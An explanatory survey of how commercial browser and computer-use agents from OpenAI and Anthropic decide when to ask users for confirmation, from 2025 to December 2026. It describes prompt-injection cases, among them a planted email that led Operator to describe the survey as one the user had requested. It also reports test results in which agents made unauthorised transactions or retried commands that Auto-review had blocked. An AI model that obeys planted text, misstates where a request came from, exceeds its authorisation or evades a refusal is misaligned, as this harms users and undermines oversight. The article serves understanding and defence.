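# Confirmation Requirements in Commercial Browser and Computer-Use Agents Since 2025

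## What a confirmation prompt is and why these agents have one

A browser agent is an AI system that navigates, clicks and types on websites for a user, often inside accounts the user has already logged in to. A computer-use agent similarly operates a whole desktop, using screenshots, mouse and keyboard, or code that controls the applications. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a browser agent called Operator to some paying subscribers in January 2025. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google and Perplexity have since released their own products.

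A confirmation prompt is a request for the user's approval that halts the agent before one action. Agents should ask for confirmation before consequential actions, which change something outside the conversation or are hard to undo. The usual cases are deletions, purchases, sent messages and disclosures of personal data. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Operator, gives the example of a user who wants every email under a certain label deleted. The agent selects the emails, reports that it is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed.

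### The loop, and what a login adds to it

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a post on the model inside Operator, describes the agent as running in a loop of perception, reasoning and action. Software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model writes out its reasoning about the next step, based on this screenshot and the earlier ones, then picks an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task finished or needs something from the user.

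The model produces a description of an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, carries out the action and sends back the new screen. OpenAI describes this process step by step in *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents. A confirmation prompt can go between the model's choice of an action and the harness's execution of it. Models can now return several actions in one reply (click, type, take a screenshot), and one such batch can complete a multistep operation. In *Computer use tool*, Anthropic therefore advises developers who want human approval to put the check before each action in the batch.

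Some agents work from text instead of pictures. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed security design for browser agents, focuses on those that read an outline of the page's headings, links and buttons. In both cases, nothing about the action itself shows whether its effects will be trivial or serious. The same click command may follow a link or delete an account, depending on the button and the scripts behind the page, and the harness cannot predict which.

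A wrong click mostly wastes time on a page where the user has no account, but in a logged-in session the shop or mail provider treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. When OpenAI launched its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, it warned users of the browser's agent mode that attackers might get past the safeguards and "take actions as you on logged in sites" (quoted in Axios, *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser*, 2025).

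Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a reminder to take medication with the wrong date on it, and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small and the model is nearly two years old, so the error rate is weak evidence about current products. The list of errors is more useful. They were ordinary mistakes that did damage because the agent was handling someone's messages, money and medicine.

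### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's system card sorts the risks by who is at fault. The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be hostile. Confirmation prompts are much more useful in some of these cases than in others.

Confirmation prompts do not stop a harmful user, because the user who wants the action done is also the one who approves it. To address this, OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse, blocking certain websites, and reviewing use afterwards.

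Confirmation prompts are meant to catch the model's mistakes. OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, and required safeguards at the risky steps. In its example, searching for shoes is low-risk, but buying them requires the user's approval because the agent may have picked the wrong pair. This is a very favourable case for human review, since the user knows which shoes they wanted and the agent has no reason to hide which ones it chose. Even so, the user can catch only the mistakes that show up in the prompt. They can easily spot a wrong recipient, but probably not that the agent chose a hotel because it misread a cancellation policy six pages earlier.

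OpenAI claimed much less for confirmations against hostile websites, which are the hard case. It wrote that confirmations still apply, "serving as speed bumps for potential attackers". Its companion post on the model classes such attacks as model mistakes, and the two do look alike to the user, since in both the agent does something the user didn't ask for. But an attacker can deliberately look for cases where the agent doesn't ask for confirmation, or asks in a way that leads the user to approve.

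### Prompt injection

Hostile websites usually attack agents through prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent may obey them as if they came from the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, with the AI as the target instead of a person.

The system card gives a harmless example. A tester asked Operator to check a Gmail inbox, where one email addressed the agent and told it to fill in a survey. The task had not mentioned a survey. With its safeguards on, Operator paused, told the user about the survey and asked whether to take it.

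A language model can follow instructions planted in an email or web page because nothing strictly separates them from its user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack in which text that someone enters on a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as an instruction. A language model, however, receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the web page as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers label the parts and train models to favour the user's request, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge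 who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

David C concludes that nobody may ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and that designers should limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that browsing makes the problem worse, because every page, advertisement and embedded document could carry an injection and because the agent can take many actions an attacker could exploit, from filling in forms to downloading files. The company added that no browser agent is immune.

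### Where the decision to ask can sit

Someone or something has to decide which of an agent's hundreds of clicks need the user's confirmation. Products make that decision in four places, and most use more than one.

The model itself can decide when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask before finalising anything with outside effects, such as submitting an order. Because the model's input includes the user's request, the page and the task history, it can distinguish a "Continue" button that opens a form from one that charges a card.

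A monitor separate from the model can trigger the confirmation prompt. Operator had a second model that watched the screen and paused the run when something looked suspicious. Google's *Computer Use*, the developer guide to the same kind of tool for its Gemini models, explains that the reply to each request may include a verdict from an internal safety system, which classes the proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. When software checks each action before it runs, in place of the user, this is called automatic action screening. In Anthropic's computer-use tool, classifiers outside the model scan the screenshots for planted instructions. When they find a likely one, they steer the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user, but the model still has to ask the question.

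Fixed rules in the product are the crudest option. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) explains that Google's Chrome checks the agent's destination against a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, without relying on a model's judgment, and requires the user's confirmation before the agent goes to one. Anthropic's browser extension has a similar rule for financial sites, according to *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

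Finally, the user can largely decide in advance when the agent must ask for approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: approving the agent's steps by hand, automatic screening, and no approvals at all. The user can also grant a site permission, which is standing approval for the agent to act on a named website.

### When the page has misled the model

If the agent is merely fallible, the choice among these places mostly affects coverage and how much the prompts annoy users. Prompt injection changes that, because the model that has accepted a planted instruction is the same model that must decide whether to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's developer guide sensibly counts only direct instructions from the user as permission, and nothing on the screen, however urgent it looks. But to apply that rule, the model must distinguish the user's words from the page's,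 and a successful injection means it has failed to do so. It may then mistake the attacker's request for the user's and see no need to ask.

Zverev and Kim's team assume the extreme case, in which an attacker chooses the model's output whenever untrusted text enters its input, while the harness keeps working as designed. This is more pessimistic than reality, since trained models resist many injections, but it helps distinguish between kinds of confirmation prompt. Under this assumption, a prompt that depends on the model's judgment gives no protection, while one that the harness raises by itself still appears.

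A monitor falls somewhere between, depending on what it reads. One that reads the same page as the agent is, in principle, open to the same trick. In Chrome, Google uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of each proposed action but no raw page content, so that text on a web page cannot reach it directly. It approves or vetoes each action based on whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Parker concedes that the critic has less context.

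Text on a page cannot stop a fixed rule from triggering, but fixed rules are coarse. A list of banks does not protect against a comment planted on a shopping site, and because the harness cannot determine what a click will do, a rule strict enough to catch every dangerous click would stop the agent constantly. Zverev and colleagues treat this as one of the central difficulties of securing browser agents. Their system still sends the user a request when an action breaks its policy, but it aims to make such requests rare.

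User settings still apply when a model has been misled. If the user approves each action by hand, a hijacked agent's clicks need approval too. But a site permission also lets a hijacked agent act on that site without asking, which is presumably why Anthropic keeps some exceptions to it, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

A confirmation prompt also has to describe the action accurately. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on human control of agents, points out that this is usually assumed without being stated. In the survey email case, Operator did ask for confirmation, but it described the survey as one "that you requested me to complete", when the request had come from the email. The tester may have sent that email from their own account, and nothing depended on the answer, but a hurried user could have taken the sentence as a reminder of something they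 had forgotten and said yes.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will succeed and aims to limit the damage. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will fool the worker, so the company caps refunds in a system the worker does not control. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url serves the same purpose. It is meant to detect when an agent that an attacker has already convinced is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This kind of prompt does not depend on the model becoming suspicious, and the user sees the data instead of the agent's description of it.

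### What asking is not

The vendors' safety pages tend to list confirmation prompts together with four other measures in these products, but the measures work differently.

When an agent refuses an action, it will not carry it out even if the user approves. Operator declined banking transactions and certain high-stakes decisions. Each company chooses which actions its agent refuses. Operator would make a purchase after asking, whereas Anthropic's permissions guide for its Chrome extension lists purchases among the prohibited actions, whatever permissions the user has granted.

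When an agent hands over a step, the user performs it, whereas after a confirmation prompt the agent still does the clicking. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a takeover mode in which the user types the password or payment details and the agent neither collects nor screenshots them. OpenAI's developer guide reserves the hand-off for a few cases, including the last step of changing a password. The user still has to check the page the agent has led them to before typing anything into it.

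When an agent requires the user to watch, it doesn't ask about any particular action. In OpenAI's watch mode, the agent pauses on sensitive sites such as email if the user becomes inactive or moves to another page, and resumes when they return. The user has to spot errors unaided, as they happen.

Withholding logins takes effect before anything has gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in Atlas's logged-out mode does not use the browser's existing cookies, the small files by which sites recognise a returning user, and starts out logged out of every site. If the model, the monitor and the user all fail to stop an attack, the attacker still has no account to act in. OpenAI suggests the mode for jobs that don't require signing in, such as holiday research. It can't be used to answer email, because that requires a login.

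## How OpenAI's agents decide when to ask

OpenAI's policy for Operator graded tasks and actions by harm and reversibility, but treated tasks differently from actions. A task is what the user wants done, such as buying a pair of shoes, and actions are the steps the model takes to do it.

Operator could do an acceptable task that included a risky step, but it had to ask the user to confirm that step. OpenAI's examples of such steps were financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Operator refused tasks that were too risky as a whole, such as buying or selling shares and the banking transactions mentioned earlier.

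Harm and reversibility don't fully explain which tasks OpenAI let Operator do. Operator could send emails but couldn't trade shares, even though someone who buys the wrong shares can sell them a minute later, perhaps at a small loss, while an email sent to a stranger can't be recalled. Regulation probably played a part, since OpenAI's usage rules for Operator named stock trading as an area where users must not automate decisions in breach of the law.

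Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model received before the user's first message, required it to get a final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects. The rule covered purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. It exempted earlier steps: "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps." The security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted the prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison published parts of it in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

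An agent filling a basket with twenty items therefore asked once, when the user could see the whole order. This kept the number of prompts down, but it protects the user only if the harm happens at the end. A web page's scripts can read a form field while someone is typing in it, so an agent that types a phone number into a malicious page has given it away even if it never submits the form. OpenAI's later rules address this.

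The same prompt listed things to refuse, including weapons, gambling, cigarettes and song lyrics. It also told Operator to leave CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, to the user. Willison was amused that OpenAI relied on an instruction to stop Operator from solving them. The prompt's rules for planted instructions were less consistent, because Operator had to ignore any instructions on the screen but also confirm with the user before following instructions from emails or websites. When it read the survey email described earlier, Operator asked the user about the survey instead of ignoring it. OpenAI also trained the model to follow the confirmation rule, but the model still decided whether to ask.

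### Watch mode, takeover mode and the injection monitor

Operator also had safeguards that did not rely on the model to request confirmation. On certain websites, watch mode paused the run when the user stopped watching. On Gmail, a warning showed the site's address and two buttons, one to keep the task paused and one to monitor it. OpenAI worried that Operator might accidentally share something sensitive on email services. Such a leak could happen without a recognisable last step, in which case a rule about last steps would not catch it.

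*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for Operator's successor, explains that after the user types a password in takeover mode, the agent tries to carry on where it left off. Takeover mode keeps the password from the model but does much less to protect the account, because the browser is still logged in when the user hands back control, and the cookies last into later sessions.

When the injection monitor paused a run, the user got a warning and had to choose whether to continue. OpenAI tuned the monitor to miss as few attacks as possible and accepted some false alarms, which came to 46 in 13,704 ordinary screens. OpenAI could update the monitor without retraining the agent. After one session in which testers found new attacks, the company had an improved version within a day.

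When the monitor pauses the agent, the user has a harder decision to make than with an ordinary confirmation prompt. Someone who wanted black running shoes can tell whether the basket contains them, but most people have never had to judge whether a paragraph in an email is an attack on the AI reading it.

In March 2025 OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to selected developers for use in their own software. It kept the injection monitor and the check for sensitive websites to warn developers of problems early. It also identified a new risk, which was that developers could edit the system message, making it easier to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbade. A year later OpenAI gave developers an approved way to change the confirmation rules.

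### ChatGPT agent and its cut connections

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent release notes* (2025). Like Operator, ChatGPT agent could browse the web, but it could also run code in a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and read the user's email and files through links to services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) kept most of Operator's rules. The agent still had to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and it did so about as often as Operator, roughly nine times in ten by OpenAI's count. It had to refuse gambling, purchases of regulated goods and transfers from financial accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users could also pause a task at any point, ask for a summary of progress, or stop the task and keep the partial results.

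OpenAI changed watch mode so that it stayed on for the rest of the run once the agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. This makes sense because the model keeps its task history as input, so anything it read in an inbox, including instructions someone planted there, is still available to it on later websites.

OpenAI added restrictions on what the agent could reach. Terminal commands could make only GET requests, which fetch data from a server, and only for images and certain datasets, such as official government ones. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations while the agent was working. It reasoned that a successful prompt injection could do more damage now that the agent had so many tools at once. To steal private information, an attacker needs an agent that has the information and can send it somewhere.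 Switching off memory reduces the information available to the agent, and restricting the terminal reduces its ways of sending it. Neither measure involves asking the user anything. OpenAI said that it might revisit both.

It is less clear what the agent did if the user didn't answer. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents on an MIT website, the agent could ask for the user's feedback and in some cases go ahead without it. The entry also lists checking out a shopping cart as a step that needs the user's input, so the agent probably went ahead without an answer only on smaller questions, such as which of two filters to apply.

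### Atlas and the user's own logins

Operator and ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser that held only the logins the user had given it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (21 October 2025) presented a browser for everyday use, with an agent that clicked and typed inside it. A user who switched on agent mode in Atlas might already be signed in to their email, bank and shopping accounts.

Logged-out mode was OpenAI's main answer to this. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, recommended it for any task that did not need the user's accounts, in a post quoted in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025). He thought logged-in mode was best for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Adding ingredients to a shopping cart, he wrote, was generally safer than a request like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".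 Users could also start a task logged out and sign in to specific sites when the task required it.

Willison thought logged-out mode was very smart, and he often has his own coding agents use a browser that way. But he objected to making users choose between logged-in and logged-out mode, a security decision most of them can't be expected to make well. The choice is also hard to get right because users have to predict what the agent will run into before it starts, whereas a confirmation prompt appears when the action is already on the screen.

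Watch mode in Atlas required the user to keep the tab active on sensitive sites, and the agent was supposed to pause if the user moved away from it. The day after the launch, Willison tested this on the code-hosting site GitHub and on an online bank. Watch mode didn't seem to start on either site, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. He tried only two sites, and switching applications may not have counted as leaving the tab, even though it meant he was no longer watching the agent. But in July OpenAI had named bank accounts as a case for watch mode.

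In December 2025, after its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections that worked on Atlas, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new version of the agent's model trained on such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. The confirmation requirements stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) still gives completing a purchase and sending an email as examples. It advises users to check that the action they are confirming is correct and that any information it would share is appropriate, and to avoid broad instructions, which give planted text more room to steer the agent.

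### GPT-5.4 and the written policy

Until March 2026 OpenAI trained its computer-use models on one confirmation policy, and the model itself enforced it. The policy was the same for everybody, and changing it meant changing the model. (Operator's system prompt had a written version too, so the break was less sharp than OpenAI makes it sound.) With GPT-5.4 the company changed the training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model that has learned to follow a confirmation policy it finds in its instructions, whatever that policy is. The arrangement works roughly like this:

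1. OpenAI sets platform-level rules for high-risk actions and puts a confirmation policy in the system message.
2. A developer who builds a product on the model can supply a different policy in the developer message, which ranks below OpenAI's rules.
3. The user's request follows, and then the screenshots and page text that come in as the agent works. Page text ranks lowest and can't authorise anything.
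4. Before a consequential step, the model checks the action against the policies and asks the user if they require it. If the developer's policy conflicts with the platform rules, the platform rules should win.

OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. A developer testing their own booking site could let the agent submit forms without asking, and a payroll company could require approval for every edit to a record, but neither should be able to waive a platform rule.

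The most obvious gain is speed, since OpenAI can fix a gap in the policy by rewriting the text, without waiting for a new model, much as it could update Operator's monitor within a day. Developers also gain some control over how often their product interrupts people. OpenAI added that it could now let end users set their own policy, such as a stricter one in some areas, but it did not offer this at launch.

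The drawback is that the policy is now text in the same input as the web pages, and it protects the user only while the model gives it precedence. Attackers previously had to get the model to break a trained habit, but a model that has learned to accept changes to its policy can also be fooled about who is making them. The earlier finding that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label is a problem for any scheme that relies on ranking instructions by their source. The platform rules also outrank the developer's only because OpenAI has trained the model to treat them that way, and no software outside the model compares the two.

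OpenAI's later models seem to respect the ranking of instructions much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, although instructions planted in pages and files still occasionally succeed. In deliberately difficult workplace tasks, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 38% of cases without the written policy that users get by default and 7.4% with it, while Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. Most of Sol's restraint therefore came from the policy, whereas Astra remains more restrained without it.

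### What developers have to build

Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products supply the harness, so they handle much of the work of asking users for confirmation. OpenAI gives them a list of actions and the degree of consent each one needs.

OpenAI requires the user to take over for a few actions: the last step of changing a password, and getting past a paywall or a safety barrier, such as the browser's warning about an insecure connection.

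The agent can take a longer list of actions, but only after asking immediately beforehand. The list covers deleting data, changing permissions or access keys, sending or posting anything in the user's name, financial transactions, installing newly downloaded software, solving CAPTCHAs, subscribing to notifications, changing system settings such as the computer's password, and medical care.

For the remaining listed actions, permission in the user's first message is enough. These actions include logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading files, moving or renaming files, passing an age check and accepting a website's "are you sure?" warning. If the user hasn't clearly given permission, the agent has to ask.

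Some of these rules are looser than those in Operator's system prompt. Operator left CAPTCHAs to the user, whereas an agent can now solve one with permission. Operator had to confirm before moving files, but an agent now needs only an instruction at the start of the task. OpenAI wrote Operator's rules for a consumer product and the newer ones for other companies' software, so the differences don't show that ChatGPT itself became looser in the same places.

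The rules on personal data are stricter. Typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmitting it, even if the agent never submits the form, and so does opening a web address that contains the information. Sensitive information includes contact details, precise location and browsing history as well as passwords and medical records. Unless the user has already given narrow and specific consent, the agent must ask before typing any of it, and must state what data it will share, who will receive it and why. Under the old last-step rule, a form could collect an address before the agent asked.

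It is also the main exception to OpenAI's advice to ask late. The agent should do as much safe work as it can and stop just before the risky step, because by then the user has something definite to approve. It can combine several risky actions in one prompt only if they are all imminent and well defined.

These lists did not change between June and December 2026, but OpenAI's instructions about enforcing them did. In June OpenAI told developers to treat the confirmation policy as part of their product design. Now it tells them to apply the rules in their application and in the environment where the actions run, and adds that instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them". The advice is sensible, but it fits a little awkwardly with OpenAI's approach to GPT-5.4, where the policy is set in instructions to the model.

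One likely reason for the firmer wording is that agents increasingly act by writing code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the browser, instead of returning one click at a time. A single program can change two hundred records, but a harness that checks for approval between actions counts the whole program as one action. The developer therefore has to build the checks into the functions that the program can call. For example, a function for sending a message would stop and wait for the user.

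OpenAI's sample code uses a cruder method, displaying each program's code on the screen and asking for approval before running it. OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and warns that removing the prompt does not add the controls the sample lacks. The prompt offers little protection to users who can't read code. If the user declines, the application must not run the program and must tell the model what did and did not happen before the model continues.

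### Codex and approval by application

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, became able to operate desktop programs on macOS in April 2026 and on Windows in late May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. It mainly asks for approval to use a whole application. According to OpenAI, Codex asks before it uses an app, and doesn't ask again for that app if the user chooses "Always allow". Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions, which is a weaker commitment than Operator's rule about the last step.

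Once a user approves a browser, Codex can use pages where they are already signed in. OpenAI advises people to keep sensitive apps closed unless the task needs them, and to choose "Always allow" only for apps they trust Codex to use without asking again.

Some limits apply whatever the user has allowed. Codex can't operate terminal programs or its own interface, because either could let it bypass its security policies. It also can't log in as the computer's administrator or approve the operating system's security and privacy prompts. If it could approve those prompts, it could widen its own access.

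In May 2026 OpenAI began letting users send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate apps on their Mac while the screen was off and locked, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Watch mode, by contrast, had stopped the agent as soon as the user looked elsewhere. The feature suits the tasks OpenAI had in mind, such as reproducing a bug that appears only in a program's graphical interface, and the user still has to have allowed each app. But OpenAI also tells Codex users to stay present for anything involving accounts, payments, passwords or security settings, which they cannot do when they are away from a locked Mac.

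### What is on sale in December 2026

Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas are no longer available. The Operator website has closed, and OpenAI now directs ChatGPT agent users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. OpenAI introduced Work on 9 July 2026, according to its release notes for business customers, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*. The company planned to announce the end of Atlas the same day and set 9 August as the date the browser would stop working, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

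Their functions are now part of ChatGPT. Codex remains as a separate view. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists desktop programs, the built-in browser and Chrome as places where ChatGPT can act on the user's own machine. The cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, is the closest equivalent to the old Operator.

| Product | Logins the agent can use | What it asks about by default |
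|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work | Those the user has entered there | Each new website, and then bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment |
| Built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | Those in the app's own browser | Each new website |
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | Those in the user's everyday browser | Websites the user has not allowed |
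| Computer Use for desktop programs | Whatever the allowed programs are signed in to | Each new program, and possibly sensitive or disruptive actions |

Most of these defaults concern which sites the agent may visit, a subject Operator's published rules barely covered. The user can choose a more permissive setting for the built-in browser, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. In the cloud browser, the user can review every request for a new site, let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or allow all websites, which OpenAI does not recommend. Even when a site is allowed, the user must still approve important actions on it, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

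The cloud browser took on riskier work within a few months. In the July 2026 version of the same help page, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and it stopped when a task needed either. Now it can do both. When it reaches a login page, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing before a secure form appears. The user types the password into the form, which passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The form replaces takeover mode for entering passwords, so the user no longer has to operate the remote browser to sign in. Takeover mode remains available for when the agent gets stuck.

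OpenAI advertises that a task in its cloud browser keeps running after the user closes the computer or switches off the phone, and pauses only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. Watch mode, which in 2025 required users to watch the agent in an email account, doesn't fit this product. A cloud browser user can sign in to an email account and leave, relying on the agent to recognise when it should stop.

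In the desktop app, a second model can also handle some approval requests. OpenAI's *Permission modes* lists three modes. The one in which the user answers requests is always available, while the other two must be switched on in the settings before use. In Auto-review, a model assesses requests for extra access. In Full access, ChatGPT can edit any file and run commands over the network without approval. Switching a mode on only adds it to the menu, and existing chats keep the mode they had.

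When Auto-review blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. In OpenAI's test of whether agents obey this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying much the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Companies can set tighter limits for their staff. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an administrator can decide whether a website approval lasts for one reply or the whole conversation, whether staff may save "Always allow" choices, and whether Auto-review applies to browser actions. Administrators can also block sites and programs, and staff approvals do not override a block. On the Mac, an administrator can stop people from enabling Codex's locked-screen feature, but the restriction does not affect anyone who has already enabled it.

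### Ordering shoes in January 2025 and in late 2026

Suppose a user asks for black running shoes in a particular size, for less than $100, from a shop where they have an account.

In January 2025 Operator would open the shop's site and search without asking. As its system prompt instructed, it would also choose a pair and add it to the cart without asking. It would hand the browser to the user to log in, and the screenshots would stop while the user typed the password. If the delivery address wasn't already saved in the account, Operator could probably type it in without asking, since that was an intermediate step. The user would take over again to enter the card details. Operator would then return to the last page, ask whether to place the order, and click the button if the user agreed. Throughout, the monitor would check the screen and pause if a product review looked like an instruction.

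In late 2026, the cloud browser would ask its first question before opening the shop's site, if the site was new. It would again search and fill the cart without asking. At the login page, the user would fill in the secure form. The next difference comes at the delivery address, which OpenAI's rules for developers treat as sensitive data. An agent following those rules would have to name the shop, say that it was about to enter the address there for delivery, and get approval before typing. It could skip this question if the user's first message had said to use their home address for delivery from that shop. The card details fall under the same rule, although the site might not support the step, in which case the user would have to complete it.

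Many shops calculate postage only after they have the address, so the agent doesn't know the final price when it asks about the address. OpenAI's rule against bundling unclear future steps prevents it from asking about payment at the same time. It would stop again once the total is on the screen and ask whether to pay.

The extra questions would help most if the shop were a fake. Under the 2025 rules, the fake shop could have the user's address before Operator asked anything, whereas in 2026 the user would have had two chances to notice the wrong name. With an honest shop, the questions mostly slow the user down, but they largely disappear with use. By the second order, the user may have allowed the site, the login may still be active, and the address may be saved in the account. The agent would then ask only once, before paying. Saying "just buy them" at the start wouldn't remove that question,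 because OpenAI's rules for developers always require approval at the time of a financial transaction.

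## How Anthropic's agents decide when to ask

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta in October 2024, three months before OpenAI released Operator, and told them to take precautions against prompt injection. The model card, which Willison quoted at the time, recommended a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), little access to sensitive data, a restricted list of websites, and a human in the loop for sensitive tasks. Anthropic has since built consumer products with elaborate rules about when Claude asks, but it still gives developers who use the tool mostly advice.

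### What Anthropic asks of developers

Anthropic wants a human to confirm decisions that might have meaningful consequences in the real world, and any task that requires affirmative consent. Its examples are accepting cookies, completing financial transactions and agreeing to terms of service. Anthropic's 2025 documentation had almost the same wording. Accepting cookies has little consequence, so it is probably listed because the click gives consent on someone else's behalf.

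Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gives developers no graded list of actions, so they have to decide which actions are consequential enough for the agent to ask the user first. For example, the developer of a restaurant-booking agent has to decide whether it should ask before making a free reservation that the user can cancel.

When Anthropic's classifiers suspect a planted instruction, they steer Claude to check where it came from. Claude may ask the user, or it may reread the conversation and reach its own conclusion. If it asks, the developer's application has to show the question to somebody and wait for an answer.

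Some applications have no user to answer a confirmation request, so developers can ask Anthropic's support staff to turn off the extra protection. This is reasonable, because an unanswered request would stall the program, but turning the protection off also removes a defence from programs that nobody is watching.

### Claude for Chrome in August 2025

Anthropic announced a browser agent, an extension called Claude for Chrome, on 26 August 2025, initially as an invite-only preview. The extension, now called Claude in Chrome, works in the user's everyday browser with their existing logins, as Atlas would two months later.

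Anthropic called permissions the first line of defence against prompt injection. Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to each website in the settings, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked Claude from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*.

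An experimental "autonomous mode" skipped most confirmation requests but kept certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic ran all its safety evaluations in this mode, so the results it published at launch measure the model and its background defences. They can't show whether users would have stopped an attack when asked to confirm an action.

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the approach the most open-eyed he had seen but still thought it was doomed. He thought it unreasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about the security risks, and later made a similar objection to the choice between logged-in and logged-out mode in Atlas. The objection seems stronger against site permissions than against action confirmations, because a user can look at a purchase before confirming it but has to predict what Claude will find on a site before granting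 access.

### Site permissions and logins

The extension still uses site permissions. On some websites Claude needs approval for every action, and the user can allow that action, always allow actions on the site, or decline. Anthropic recommends the standing permission only for sites the user completely trusts, and warns that Claude may take unintended actions across the site. The standing permission does not cover what Anthropic calls protected actions, which are downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information and granting authorizations. Users can review and revoke their site approvals.

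Trust in a site is an awkward test, because the company that runs a website often doesn't write what appears on it. A user may have good reason to trust their email provider, but strangers can put text in their inbox. Anthropic advises users to start with trusted sites and avoid those with user-generated content from unknown sources. Taken literally, this advice rules out most webmail, although answering email is an obvious use for the product.

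According to Anthropic, a company's administrator can limit Claude to approved sites or block particular ones, overriding the user's own permissions. The extension is on by default on the Team plan and off by default on the Enterprise plan.

Claude's desktop app also has a built-in browser, which is separate from the user's own and starts without their logins. In this browser, Claude asks permission before acting on a site for the first time, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*.

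The first time the separate browser opens, however, it offers to import cookies from the user's everyday browser. Every site in the list starts selected, and the user has to clear the ones they don't want. Banking, email and sign-in sites are labeled and listed first, but a user who clicks "confirm" without reading the list hands over all their logins at once, and the separate browser then protects them much less.

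Claude can sign in to accounts through the password manager 1Password, using an integration that is in beta on Macs. Claude requests the login, the user approves it with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. This is one of the stronger approvals in the product because a hijacked model can't supply a fingerprint. As with OpenAI's takeover mode, though, Claude can use the account after the login.

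### Manual approval: from one plan to many actions

By late 2026, the extension let users choose from three permission modes in a menu next to the chat box. "Manually approve", formerly called "Ask before acting", works in two quite different ways, depending on the user's version of the side panel.

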